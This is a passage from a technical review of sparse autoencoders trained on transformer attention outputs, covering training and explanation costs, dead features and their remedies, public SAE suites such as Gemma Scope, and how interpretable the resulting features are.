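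Separate SAEs for each head have no single feature for a property that spans heads. A property spread over three heads needs three entries, so the same 24,576 entries will cover fewer distinct properties, and someone has to notice which entries belong together. Giving each head a fixed 2,048 entries also means guessing how much each head does, while a joint SAE can give more of its dictionary to heads that do more. If every head instead gets 24,576 features of its own, the saving disappears, because the heads' combined input is as wide as the joint SAE's ($12 \times 64 = 768$).

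### What real runs have cost

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens for each. Each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100. By the formula, training one takes $10^{18}$ operations, and running the model up to layer 12 takes roughly as many again. If the 12 hours include both, the GPU ran at about 15% of its peak speed. At the same rate, the GPT-2 Small SAE would take about 40 minutes, including the time to compute the activations.

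Small experiments cost even less. Training six SAEs on 200 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,000 features and a different level of sparsity, cost about a dollar, including the activations. By the formulas, this takes about half the computation of one of the 12-hour runs, which would cost 24 dollars at an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour. Much of the difference in cost must come from the price of the hardware and how well the software uses it.

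Longer runs show the same unevenness. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses SAEs to help choose training data, reports 116 A100-hours for an SAE on layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for one on the same layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both runs used the same 80 GB of text and 64 features per input dimension. The second model is narrower, so by the formula its SAE should have needed just over half the compute, but it took three times as long.

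One training run is rarely enough. With an L1 or L0 penalty, the researcher sets the penalty's strength but learns how many features are active only after training, so reaching a particular sparsity takes several runs. Korznikov and colleagues compared three SAE designs at five levels of sparsity. At 12 hours per run, that is 180 GPU-hours for one layer, not counting their random controls. McDougall and colleagues reduced the guesswork with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the actual and desired number of active features. Testing whether features are real also requires more training. Training a second SAE from a different random start doubles the compute, and so does training a control SAE on a model with random weights.

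For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained and released more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately, with 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE. The project used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. By the usual estimate for GPT-3, this is more than $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about a million times as many as in the GPT-2 Small example. Lieberum and colleagues also estimate that the project used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters.

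### Fitting a large dictionary on one GPU

For very large dictionaries, memory becomes the limit before training time does. An SAE with 1,048,576 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 4.8 billion weights. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight. At 32 bits each, the weight, its gradient and the two averages take 16 bytes per weight, or 77 GB for the whole SAE, which leaves almost no room for anything else on an 80 GB GPU.

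*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes fitting a million-feature SAE and the language model together on one H100. The training code stored the weights at 16 bits and the running averages at 8, and it recalculated the largest intermediate results in blocks instead of keeping them in memory. Each batch of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds. At that rate, 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. The trial lasted only 200 steps, so it shows that an SAE of this size can be trained but not that it would be any good. The quality tests only went up to half that size.

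On smaller residual-stream SAEs, the 8-bit averages had no detectable effect on 113 classification tasks. But on tokens at the start of a text, the 8-bit version's reconstruction error was 23 times that of full precision. These tokens are rare, their activations are about 14 times larger than usual in Gemma 2 2B, and the training data left them out. Stochastic rounding reduced the error to about twice that of full precision, for 1.6% more time per step. It rounds up or down at random, so that small updates are correct on average instead of vanishing.

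JumpReLU SAEs had a different problem. With the same settings, 17 features were active per token at full precision and 70 with 8-bit averages, but the training loss did not show the problem. chanind-goodfire found that the updates to the thresholds were so small that rounding erased them, and largely fixed this by keeping the averages for the thresholds at full precision.

Switch SAEs also save time by dividing the dictionary into groups and sending each activation to only one group, so each step uses a fraction of the weights. On a cloud machine with a 16 GB GPU, a switch SAE with 24,576 features trained on 300 million saved residual-stream activations from GPT-2 Small in 26 minutes. An ordinary TopK SAE on the same machine ran at about a tenth of the speed.

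### Explaining the features

After training, researchers usually ask a language model to describe what each feature responds to, because there are thousands of features. The price depends mostly on how much the descriptions are checked. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), describing one residual-stream feature of GPT-2 cost about 0.02 cents with GPT-4o-mini and about 0.3 cents with GPT-4o. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes a description, tests it on new text, criticises it and revises it four times. This takes 13 language-model calls per feature and costs 34 times as much as a single description in the same setup. The total per feature is 0.6 cents with GPT-4o-mini and up to 13 cents with frontier models at list prices. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model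 of protein structure, reports spending $28.76 to judge whether 141 features were interpretable, or about 20 cents each.

None of these prices comes from attention features, but they give an idea of the bill for one layer of GPT-2 Small:

| Method | Cents per feature | Dollars for 24,576 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One description, GPT-4o-mini | 0.02 | 5 |
| One description, GPT-4o | 0.3 | 75 |
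| Four rounds of revision, GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 150 |
| Four rounds of revision, frontier models | up to 13 | up to 3,200 |
| Repeated interpretability judgements | 20 | 5,000 |

Training this SAE costs less than 2 dollars, assuming 2 dollars per GPU-hour, so even the cheapest descriptions cost more than the training. Describing attention features may cost more than the table shows, because a good description should cover the source tokens as well as the token where the feature is active, which requires longer prompts.

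A cheaper model can explain features almost as well as a more expensive one. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger models write better descriptions, but the benefit levels off. Descriptions from Claude and from an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters got very similar scores.

Explaining fewer features saves more. For the protein model, judging a full dictionary of 2,048 features would cost about 420 dollars, while judging only those that recur in independently trained dictionaries would cost about 43. But this filter needs the extra dictionaries, and it discards good features. Of the 141 features, the full procedure found 17 interpretable, and the filter kept 9 of those. Researchers studying a particular behaviour can instead explain only the features that most affect the model's predictions on a prompt. *Prune, Interpret,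 Evaluate* (2026) does this for cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that rebuild the outputs of MLP layers. It took about 4,000 active features picked at random to match the effect of 100 selected ones. Even at 13 cents each, 100 explanations cost 13 dollars.

### Compared with ablating whole heads

Ablating the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small one at a time on 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens each means running the model on 2.9 million tokens. At about $2.5 \times 10^8$ operations per token, including the final prediction, the total is $7 \times 10^{14}$ operations, a hundredth of the compute for training one SAE on one layer. Nothing has to be stored, and the result is a list of 144 effects that one person can read.

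Once the SAE is trained, ablating its features also takes little compute. If 20 features are active on the last token of a prompt, testing each one there takes 20 runs, compared with 144 for the heads. Most of the extra work of using features is therefore in training the SAE before the first experiment and explaining what the features mean afterwards.

### When a ready-made suite is enough

For several open models, other people have already paid for the training. These are the attention SAEs in the three large public suites:

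| Suite | Model | Layers | Features per SAE | Sparsity (L0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | 16K, 65K | several levels |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | 16K, 131K | several levels |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | all | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | the same five | four per model | 16K, 64K, 256K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | all 32 | 32K, 128K | one level per size |

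The four layers with the wider choice are at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. Counting from zero, they are layers 5, 9, 12 and 15 in the 270M model; 7, 13, 17 and 22 in the 1B; 9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4B; 12, 24, 31 and 41 in the 12B; and 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B. McDougall and colleagues also trained million-feature SAEs at these layers, but only for the residual stream. Every SAE also has a version for the chat-tuned model, whereas the original Gemma Scope has no attention SAEs for chat-tuned models.

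In the download folders for the 4B chat model, McDougall and colleagues call the four-layer set "attn_out" and the full set "attn_out_all". The names are misleading because these SAEs read the concatenated head outputs before $W_O$ is applied. For most purposes, they recommend using the four-layer set with 64K or 256K features and an L0 between 30 and 60, but this advice is for the residual stream. Tracing a computation through the whole model requires the full set, which has no 64K dictionaries and no middle level of sparsity.

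A suite makes training unnecessary for questions about how one of these models processes ordinary text at one of these sites. For a model that has been fine-tuned further, a suite can still shorten training. McDougall and colleagues made their chat versions by continuing to train the existing SAEs on conversations, and they report that this is faster than starting again. Separate SAEs for each head, SAEs on values, queries or keys, and SAEs for any model outside the suites still need to be trained from scratch.

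The suites are also of little use for some tests of whether features are real. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra random starts for only one combination of dictionary size and L0 at the four selected layers. At any other setting, checking whether a feature recurs from a different random start requires a new training run. Comparing a feature with what an SAE finds in a model with random weights also requires one.

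## Why do so many features in attention autoencoders never activate?

SAEs trained on attention outputs have far more dead features than SAEs trained elsewhere in the same model. Wang and colleagues trained two SAEs on layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, each with 32,768 features and an L0 of 64, and counted dead features over 10 million tokens. In the SAE trained on the attention output, 76% of features were dead, compared with 0.1% in the one trained on the residual stream. They link the difference to the fact that attention outputs vary mainly within a limited part of the space available to them, while an SAE's features start out pointing in random directions.

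### How much of the space attention outputs fill

Activations can have 4,096 coordinates and still vary mostly along a few directions. Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the centred data and gives each a singular value $\sigma_k$, which is proportional to the standard deviation along it. The effective rank summarises how evenly these values are spread:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

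The effective rank is 4 when all four singular values are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. For the values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The exponent is 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.260 + 0.260 ≈ 1.213, so the effective rank is $e^{1.213}$, or about 3.36 out of a possible 4.

By this measure, attention outputs fill about 60% of their dimensions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream fill about 90%. For GPT-2 the figures are 515 of 768 dimensions for the attention output, 703 for the MLP output and 656 for the residual stream. In the first version of the same paper, *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) instead counted the directions needed to account for 99% of the variance. They again got about 60% for attention outputs and over 90% for the other two.

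The unused directions also matter little for the model's predictions. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only the strongest 39.1% of directions in the attention output recovers over 99% of the loss. The same recovery requires 95.3% of directions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. These percentages probably understate the difference, because zeroing the residual stream does far more damage.

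The pattern has exceptions in which the residual stream has the lower effective rank. On computer code, the effective rank in the middle of Qwen3-8B is 2,000 for the residual stream and 2,410 for the attention output. In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream's effective rank is also lower on ordinary text, at 990 compared with 1,122.

### Overlapping heads

Each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads that output 128 numbers each, for a total of 4,096. The residual stream is also 4,096 numbers wide, so the heads can cover every dimension of it only if their output directions don't overlap. Suppose two heads output two numbers each and write into a four-dimensional residual stream. If head A writes along the first and second directions and head B along the second and third, their sum covers only three dimensions.

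In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank to this kind of overlap. Their measurements show only that $W_O$ shrinks the weakest output directions, which could result from overlap or from heads that write weakly along some of their own directions.

Each head has its own coordinates in the concatenated head outputs, $z$, so overlap between heads cannot reduce the dimension. Wang and colleagues compared effective ranks across sites in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, and they take the values for $z$ as further evidence that $W_O$ compresses the head outputs. This is a reason to expect fewer dead features in SAEs trained on $z$, such as those in Gemma Scope. But all the attention SAEs in their experiments were trained on the attention output, so they did not test this prediction. SAEs trained on $z$ may still have some dead features, because the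 uneven variance among the strongest output directions comes largely from $z$.

The effective rank of $z$ also depends on the partly arbitrary scale of each head. If one head's values were 100 times larger and its block of $W_O$ 100 times smaller, nearly all the variance of $z$ would lie in that head's 128 dimensions. In an SAE trained on $z$, features that reconstruct that head would then reduce the loss far more than features that reconstruct the others.

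### How a feature gets stuck

Suppose a TopK SAE keeps one feature per token, and the third number in every activation is zero. Feature A starts with the direction (1, 0, 0) and feature B with (0.28, 0, 0.96). Both have length one, but B points mostly along the third axis, where the activations are always zero. For the activation (5, 0, 0), the dot product with A is 5 and with B is 1.4, so the SAE keeps A and sets B to zero. B is zero on every other activation too, because whenever its dot product is positive, A's is larger.

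A slight change to B's weights would then leave its activation at zero and the reconstruction unchanged, so its gradient is zero and training doesn't update those weights. B can become active only if other weights change, for example if A's direction changes.

The contrast is less sharp in real dictionaries, because hardly any random direction in 4,096 dimensions points as far outside the data as B does. If the data filled 60% of the dimensions evenly, nearly every random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside that space, and no group of features would start out much less likely to fire than the rest. The gap probably develops during training, as updates turn the features that fire towards directions the data occupy. Their readings then tend to grow, while the features that have not fired stay as they were.

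*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives some support for this. It mostly covers residual-stream activations, from models of language, images, proteins and DNA. In Evo1, a DNA model, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of features were dead before training began, even with centred data. When the researchers gradually evened out the variance, the share of dead features fell steadily to zero. In GPT-2 and Pythia, where the variance is much more even, centring alone left no features dead at the start. Attention outputs are far closer to GPT-2's residual stream than to Evo1's, so most of their dead features probably die after training starts.

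Simon and colleagues mainly study another cause, a large average activation. If $\mu$ is the average, a feature's reading splits into a constant and a varying part:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

When $\mu$ is large, a feature that points away from it has a negative reading on every input. The predicted share of such features at the start of training is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ for a test on 100,000 inputs, where $\gamma$ is the length of $\mu$ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is almost zero at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$. In a TopK SAE, many more features die because the ones best aligned with $\mu$ are selected on every input.

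This kind of offset could also explain some of the dead attention features. Wang and colleagues compute effective rank on centred activations, so their measure is unaffected by an offset, and their SAEs start with all biases at zero. Starting the bias at the average activation removes the offset without adding computation to each training step, and a comparison with SAEs trained this way would show how many features still never activate.

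### How well effective rank predicts dead features

The case for low rank as a cause began with a correlation. Across the Llama Scope SAEs, Wang and colleagues found more dead features where the effective rank was lower, which meant every attention output and the last two MLP outputs. They then trained their own SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. With 32,768 features, the shares of dead features were:

| Layer and site | Effective rank (of 4,096) | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
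| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs have more dead features in every layer, but effective rank does not explain the differences between layers at the same site. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have nearly the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, 46% of features are dead in one SAE and 0.3% in the other. At an L0 of 128, the attention output of layer 23 has more dead features than that of layer 15, even though layer 23 has the higher effective rank.

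Sparsity also contributes, since each feature has fewer chances to fire when fewer are active per token. Larger dictionaries have a higher share of dead features but also more live ones. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features on the attention output of layer 15, at an L0 of 64, raised the dead share from 42% to 67% and the number of live features from about 9,600 to 21,300.

The first version of the paper called low rank "a fundamental cause" of dead features. The February 2026 revision calls it a key factor and says the causal mechanism is unresolved. It lists optimisation and competition between features as possible explanations.

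### Keeping features alive

Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used, periodically gives dead features new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss, often called AuxK. At each step it takes the error left by the live features, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and asks the dead features with the largest readings to reconstruct it:

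$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the dead features' reconstruction. Wang and colleagues use $\alpha = 1/32$ and 512 dead features at a time. AuxK gives dead features a gradient only if their readings are positive. Simon and colleagues found that it therefore does little for features whose readings have been pushed below zero by a large average activation.

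Active Subspace Initialization (ASI), the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, changes only the starting weights. It takes the $d_{\text{init}}$ strongest singular directions of a sample of centred activations as the columns of a matrix $V$. It then projects the random starting directions, written as the rows of $W_D$, onto the space they span, and copies the result to the encoder:

$$W_D \leftarrow W_D\, V V^\top, \qquad W_E = W_D^\top$$

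In the toy case, $V$ would hold the first two coordinate directions, and B would change from (0.28, 0, 0.96) to (0.28, 0, 0). Its dot product with the activation (5, 0, 0) would still be 1.4, so projection alone would not make it outscore A, but B would no longer add an error to the third coordinate whenever it fired. In practice the subspace has 768 of 4,096 dimensions, and anything from 256 to 2,048 works about as well. Projecting onto a random subspace made the SAEs worse, so the benefit comes from matching the subspace to the data. On the residual stream of layer 15, ASI made little difference.

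This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, but it does not separate the effect of low rank from that of the average activation. If the average activation points partly outside the chosen subspace, the projection also reduces each feature's alignment with that average, so fewer features start with readings that are always negative.

How much ASI helps also depends on the training schedule. He et al. trained Llama Scope with $K$ falling from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of training, because some features otherwise stayed inactive until halfway through. They used no auxiliary loss and reported that dead features were rarely an issue. ASI did not help when Wang et al. combined it with a falling $K$. It also did little for JumpReLU SAEs that began with many active features, apparently because the features drifted out of the subspace before sparsity increased. For such schedules,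 they suggest training on a lower-dimensional version of the data until L0 reaches its target.

SparseAdam addresses a problem with how Adam updates features that rarely activate. Adam divides its running average of a weight's gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. While a feature is silent, both averages decay towards zero. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first gradient after a long silence produces a step of $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2 times the normal size. Even if the feature then goes silent again, the running average of the gradient keeps moving the weights, so that one gradient moves them by about 32 normal steps in total. A change this large can leave the feature permanently inactive. SparseAdam updates the weights and their averages only when the gradient is not zero, so the averages don't decay while a feature is silent.

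### What the extra features add

The largest test used about a million features on the attention output of layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Plain TopK training left 87% of them dead, while ASI combined with SparseAdam left less than 1%. ASI alone left many features dead, more than AuxK did. ASI also reduced dead parameters in Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. The standard for a live feature is low, since it only has to fire once in 10 million tokens. With 50 of a million features active per token, the average feature fires once every 20,000 tokens.

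Reviving features improves reconstruction less than the counts suggest. These are averages over three random starts for SAEs with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, again on the attention output of layer 15:

| Training method | Dead features | Normalised squared error | Increase in the model's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| TopK with AuxK | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
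| TopK with ASI | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

Both remedies roughly double the number of live features, but AuxK reduces the error by only 3% and ASI by 5%. An SAE with fewer dead features can also have a higher error. On the attention output of layer 7, AuxK left 98 features dead and ASI left 5,308, but AuxK's error was 0.298 and ASI's was 0.289. At the largest sizes, AuxK also had fewer dead features than ASI alone but a higher error, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the features AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction.

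Starting every feature inside the active subspace could make an SAE miss weak but meaningful directions. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing live features with the subspace that the activations barely occupy. With or without ASI, no feature had a cosine similarity above 0.15 with that subspace, and the reconstruction errors there were almost the same (0.0033 and 0.0035). Either those directions contain little to find, or their signal is too weak for both methods to detect.

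In a blinded evaluation, they also scored how easy 50 random features from each SAE were to understand, from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). With ASI, 31 of 50 scored 4 or 5, compared with 30 for plain TopK, and 8 in each group showed no pattern. A sample of this size could easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points in either direction.

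## What do the features respond to, and how interpretable are they?

SAE features come out of training without labels. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers read a dashboard, a page that collects examples of text on which the feature is active and some calculations from its weights. Kissane and colleagues adapted an existing dashboard design to attention features. For each feature it shows:

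- the 20 examples on which the feature is most active
- random examples from lower ranges of activation
- the source tokens that contributed most to each top example, according to direct feature attribution
- each head's share of the feature's direction
- the words that the feature makes more or less likely to come next

The last item comes from the weights alone. The output matrix $W_O$ carries the feature's direction $d_k$ into the residual stream, and the model's final matrix, $W_U$, converts a residual-stream vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. For a feature with activation $f_k$, the direct effect on these scores is roughly

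$$f_k\, W_U W_O\, d_k$$

This leaves out everything later layers do with the feature, so it should be a better guide in the last layers than in the first.

Source tokens can change how a person reads a feature. One feature in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small is active in "suspects, aged 16 to", and also in numbered lists, footnotes and dates. Its main source token is an earlier "16", and it raises the score of "17" the most, so it is better described as counting on from 16. Without the source token and the effect on "17", it might pass for a general number feature.

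### How many features people can interpret

Kissane and colleagues sampled 30 live features from each SAE and judged how many had a clear explanation. They used a fairly strict standard, looking for a pattern that held in all 20 top examples and throughout the random ones. Besides GPT-2 Small, they tested one layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and one layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer model made for interpretability research. All the SAEs read the concatenated head outputs.

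| Model | Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
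| GPT-2 Small | 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L | 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B | 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

The intervals are wide because 30 features are a small sample. In layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, the raters could interpret 24 of 30, which is compatible with any true share between 61.4% and 92.3%. If the true share were 61.4%, a sample would contain 24 or more interpretable features only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 92.3%, a sample would contain 24 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. So the gap between 80% in layer 5 and 60% in layer 8 could easily be due to chance.

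Pooling the layers gives a firmer result. Raters could interpret about 160 of 180 features (89%) in the first six layers of GPT-2 Small, and about 128 of 180 (71%) in the last six. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Features in later layers may be less clean, or they may be more abstract and so harder to recognise on a dashboard.

The intervals also cover only sampling error, not the raters' mistakes. The raters were two of the paper's authors, and the team expected errors in both directions, since a rater might see one pattern in a feature that has several or miss an abstract pattern. The percentages exclude dead features. About 24% of the GELU-2L dictionary was dead, so 83% of its live features is about 63% of all its entries.

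The lower figure for Gemma-2B is hard to interpret. That SAE has a much higher L0, was trained with a different method and covers a single layer, and the figure's interval includes the 80% average for GPT-2 Small.

### Families of features

Kissane and colleagues found three families of features in every model they studied. Induction features predict the next token in a repeated sequence, like the "board" in the earlier "blackboard" example. The researchers knew of no induction features in SAEs trained on MLP layers and suggested that this family is unique to attention.

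Local context features are active for a short stretch of text with a clear end. One in GELU-2L is active inside questions that start with "Which" and raises the score of the question mark. Most of the variation in its activation comes from "Which" as a source token, and this share exceeds 95% when the activation is above 2. Three heads each contribute more than a tenth. High-level context features have no clear end. One stays active through nearly all of a text about pets and makes words such as "dog" and "canine" more likely. A single head can compute it by looking back for pet-related words.

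GPT-2 Small has further families that the researchers did not come across in GELU-2L:

- Duplicate-token features, in layer 3, are active on a token that has appeared before. Their source is the earlier copy, whereas the source of an induction feature is the token after the earlier copy.
- Successor features, such as the one that counts on from 16, continue sequences of numbers, dates or letters.
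- Name-mover features, in the later layers, predict a name that appeared earlier, such as "James".
- Suppression features, in layer 10, lower the score of a word that appeared earlier, such as "paper".
- An n-gram feature in layer 9 predicts "half" after phrases like "two and a".

The n-gram feature surprised the researchers because predicting "half" depends on both the current words and a number before them, and they would have expected an MLP layer to combine the two. The other families match behaviours that earlier studies had found in attention heads. This is some evidence that the SAEs pick up what the heads do, but people also find familiar patterns more easily, so the list probably overstates how much of an attention layer's work these families account for.

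### Testing the "board" feature

Kissane and colleagues examined one induction feature in the last layer of GELU-2L in detail. From its dashboard, they guessed that it is active on the second X in text of the form "X board … X", where X can be any token. They then wrote a simple rule that marks every such position, so they could compare the feature with the rule over a large amount of text.

The specificity test measures how often the rule agrees when the feature is active. It nearly always agreed at high activations, but there were many false positives at low ones. The researchers suggest three causes. First, their rule misses looser cases of induction, which they confirmed by reading examples. Second, the dictionary may be too small, so the SAE reconstructs properties it has no feature for by weakly activating several unrelated features. Third, features that share dimensions interfere with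 one another. The last two are plausible, but they could be used to explain away almost any weak activation that doesn't fit.

Specificity also depends on whether we count tokens or weight them by activation. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. It has strength 10 on 100 of them, all of which fit the description, and strength 1 on the other 900, a quarter of which fit. Then 325 of the 1,000 tokens fit, or about 33%. Weighted by activation, the share is (1,000 + 225)/1,900, or about 64%. Kissane and colleagues also plotted the weighted version for the "board" feature, and most of the total activation came from real cases of "board" induction. They prefer the weighted version because large activations have larger effects on the model's predictions.

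To test sensitivity, the researchers looked for positions where the rule applied but the feature did not activate. They found 68 in a million tokens and read all of them. Each fitted the pattern, but "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because another continuation was more likely. For example, in one piece of code "Board" follows "on" early in the text, but later "on" is followed by "Challenge", "Offer" and other words. The researchers therefore attribute these misses to the rule.

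That is reasonable, but it changes the hypothesis after the fact, from "the pattern occurs" to "the pattern occurs and makes 'board' a good prediction". A stricter test would be to write down the new rule and then try it on fresh text. The count of 68 is also hard to interpret without the total number of positions the rule marked. If the rule marked 100 positions in the million tokens, the feature's sensitivity was 32%, and if it marked 1,000, the sensitivity was 93%.

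The researchers also tried to rule out other descriptions. In a random sequence of tokens that repeats, the feature was active only where "board" came next, whereas a feature for induction in general would have been active throughout. It was inactive at the end of "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where a feature that responded whenever "board" was likely would have been active. It became active there when the researchers mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. The top examples alone might not have been enough to distinguish these descriptions.

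One induction head accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation, and most of the information that head moves comes from earlier "board" tokens. Removing the feature increased the model's loss, and 82% of the increase came from places where "board" was the correct next token. This makes it one of the best-supported attention features, but few others have been tested as thoroughly, and the model has only two layers.

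### One feature for every word

GELU-2L has hundreds of features like this one. Kissane and colleagues selected 586 for which the induction head's share of the direction was at least 60%, about 5% of the live dictionary. For each feature, they took the token whose score it raises most and checked 200 texts containing that token. They expected the feature to be inactive before the token's first appearance in a given phrase and active before later ones. Of the 586 features, 450 behaved this way more than 60% of the time, compared with 3 of 500 features to which the induction head contributed little.

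If every word needs its own induction feature, dictionaries have to be very wide. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of entries in its SAE, and suppression features could require another 50,000 entries. Larger models often have larger vocabularies. Gemma 3's has about 260,000 tokens, roughly the number of features in the widest attention SAEs of Gemma Scope 2. Since training compute grows in proportion to dictionary size, a complete SAE would take a great deal of compute to train if there were even a few such families of features.

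The number of features doesn't show how many separate mechanisms the model has. An induction head can copy many words with the same weights. An SAE splits this ability into one feature per word because one active feature is sparser than several.

### How automated scoring works

In automated scoring, a language model explains a feature, and then a language model uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o for both steps. In the first, GPT-4o received the eight texts on which a feature was most active, with an activation value beside every token, and summarised the pattern in a sentence. In the second, it received that sentence and eight texts without the values, four top-activating and four random, and predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.

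The usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 8, 0, 4 and 0 on the five words "the red and crimson flag". From the explanation "the word *red*", a language model might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is

$$\frac{56}{\sqrt{51.2 \times 80}} = 0.875$$

although the explanation misses one of the two words on which the feature is active. Correlation gives most weight to the strongest activations, so a high score is compatible with a description that is too narrow.

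For attention features, the same study also scored explanations of the source tokens. GPT-4o was given how much each earlier token contributed to an activation, described these source tokens, and then predicted the contributions in other texts. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, for instance by describing where the "Which" feature is active without mentioning "Which".

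McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test for Gemma Scope 2. A language model saw sequences on which a feature was active and others on which it was not, and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then had to sort a mixed list of sequences into the two groups. The test ignores how strong the activations are and where in the sequence they occur. It can also give high scores to explanations that are too broad. For example, "animals" would pass for a feature that responds only to cats, because few randomly chosen texts are about other animals.

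### Scores for attention features

He and colleagues compared attention SAEs with Lorsa, their sparse replacement for attention layers, on the 12-layer model Pythia-160M. The SAEs read the attention output and had as many features as Lorsa had units. The researchers scored the interpretability of 100 features and 100 units in each layer, on both top activations and source tokens, for 24 comparisons in total. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. At a 5% threshold, about one of 24 comparisons would differ by chance, so some of the nine differences are probably real. But some favor Lorsa and others favor the SAEs, and neither method is clearly easier to interpret.

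Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers, as the human ratings did in GPT-2 Small. He et al. suggest that units may be more polysemantic there, or that automated scoring works poorly with information from far back in the text. The scores also don't cover inactive features, which made up most of each attention SAE's dictionary.

There is less evidence for larger models. For Gemma 2 9B, Gemini Flash wrote explanations for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs and predicted the features' activations. Features from the concatenated head outputs seemed to score lower than those from the MLP output or the residual stream. However, the comparison mixes SAEs with very different numbers of active features, and Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations. In Wang and colleagues' blinded evaluation of Llama-3.1-8B, about 60% of attention features received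 high ratings. This share was lower than the average for GPT-2 Small, but the raters used a different scale.

The published interpretability scores for Gemma Scope 2 are for the residual stream of the 1B model. In those scores, McDougall and colleagues found that features that fire less often tend to be slightly easier to interpret. A rare feature often has a narrow trigger, which is easier to describe and to tell apart from random text. If this also holds for attention SAEs, high-level context features should score worse than induction features for a single word.

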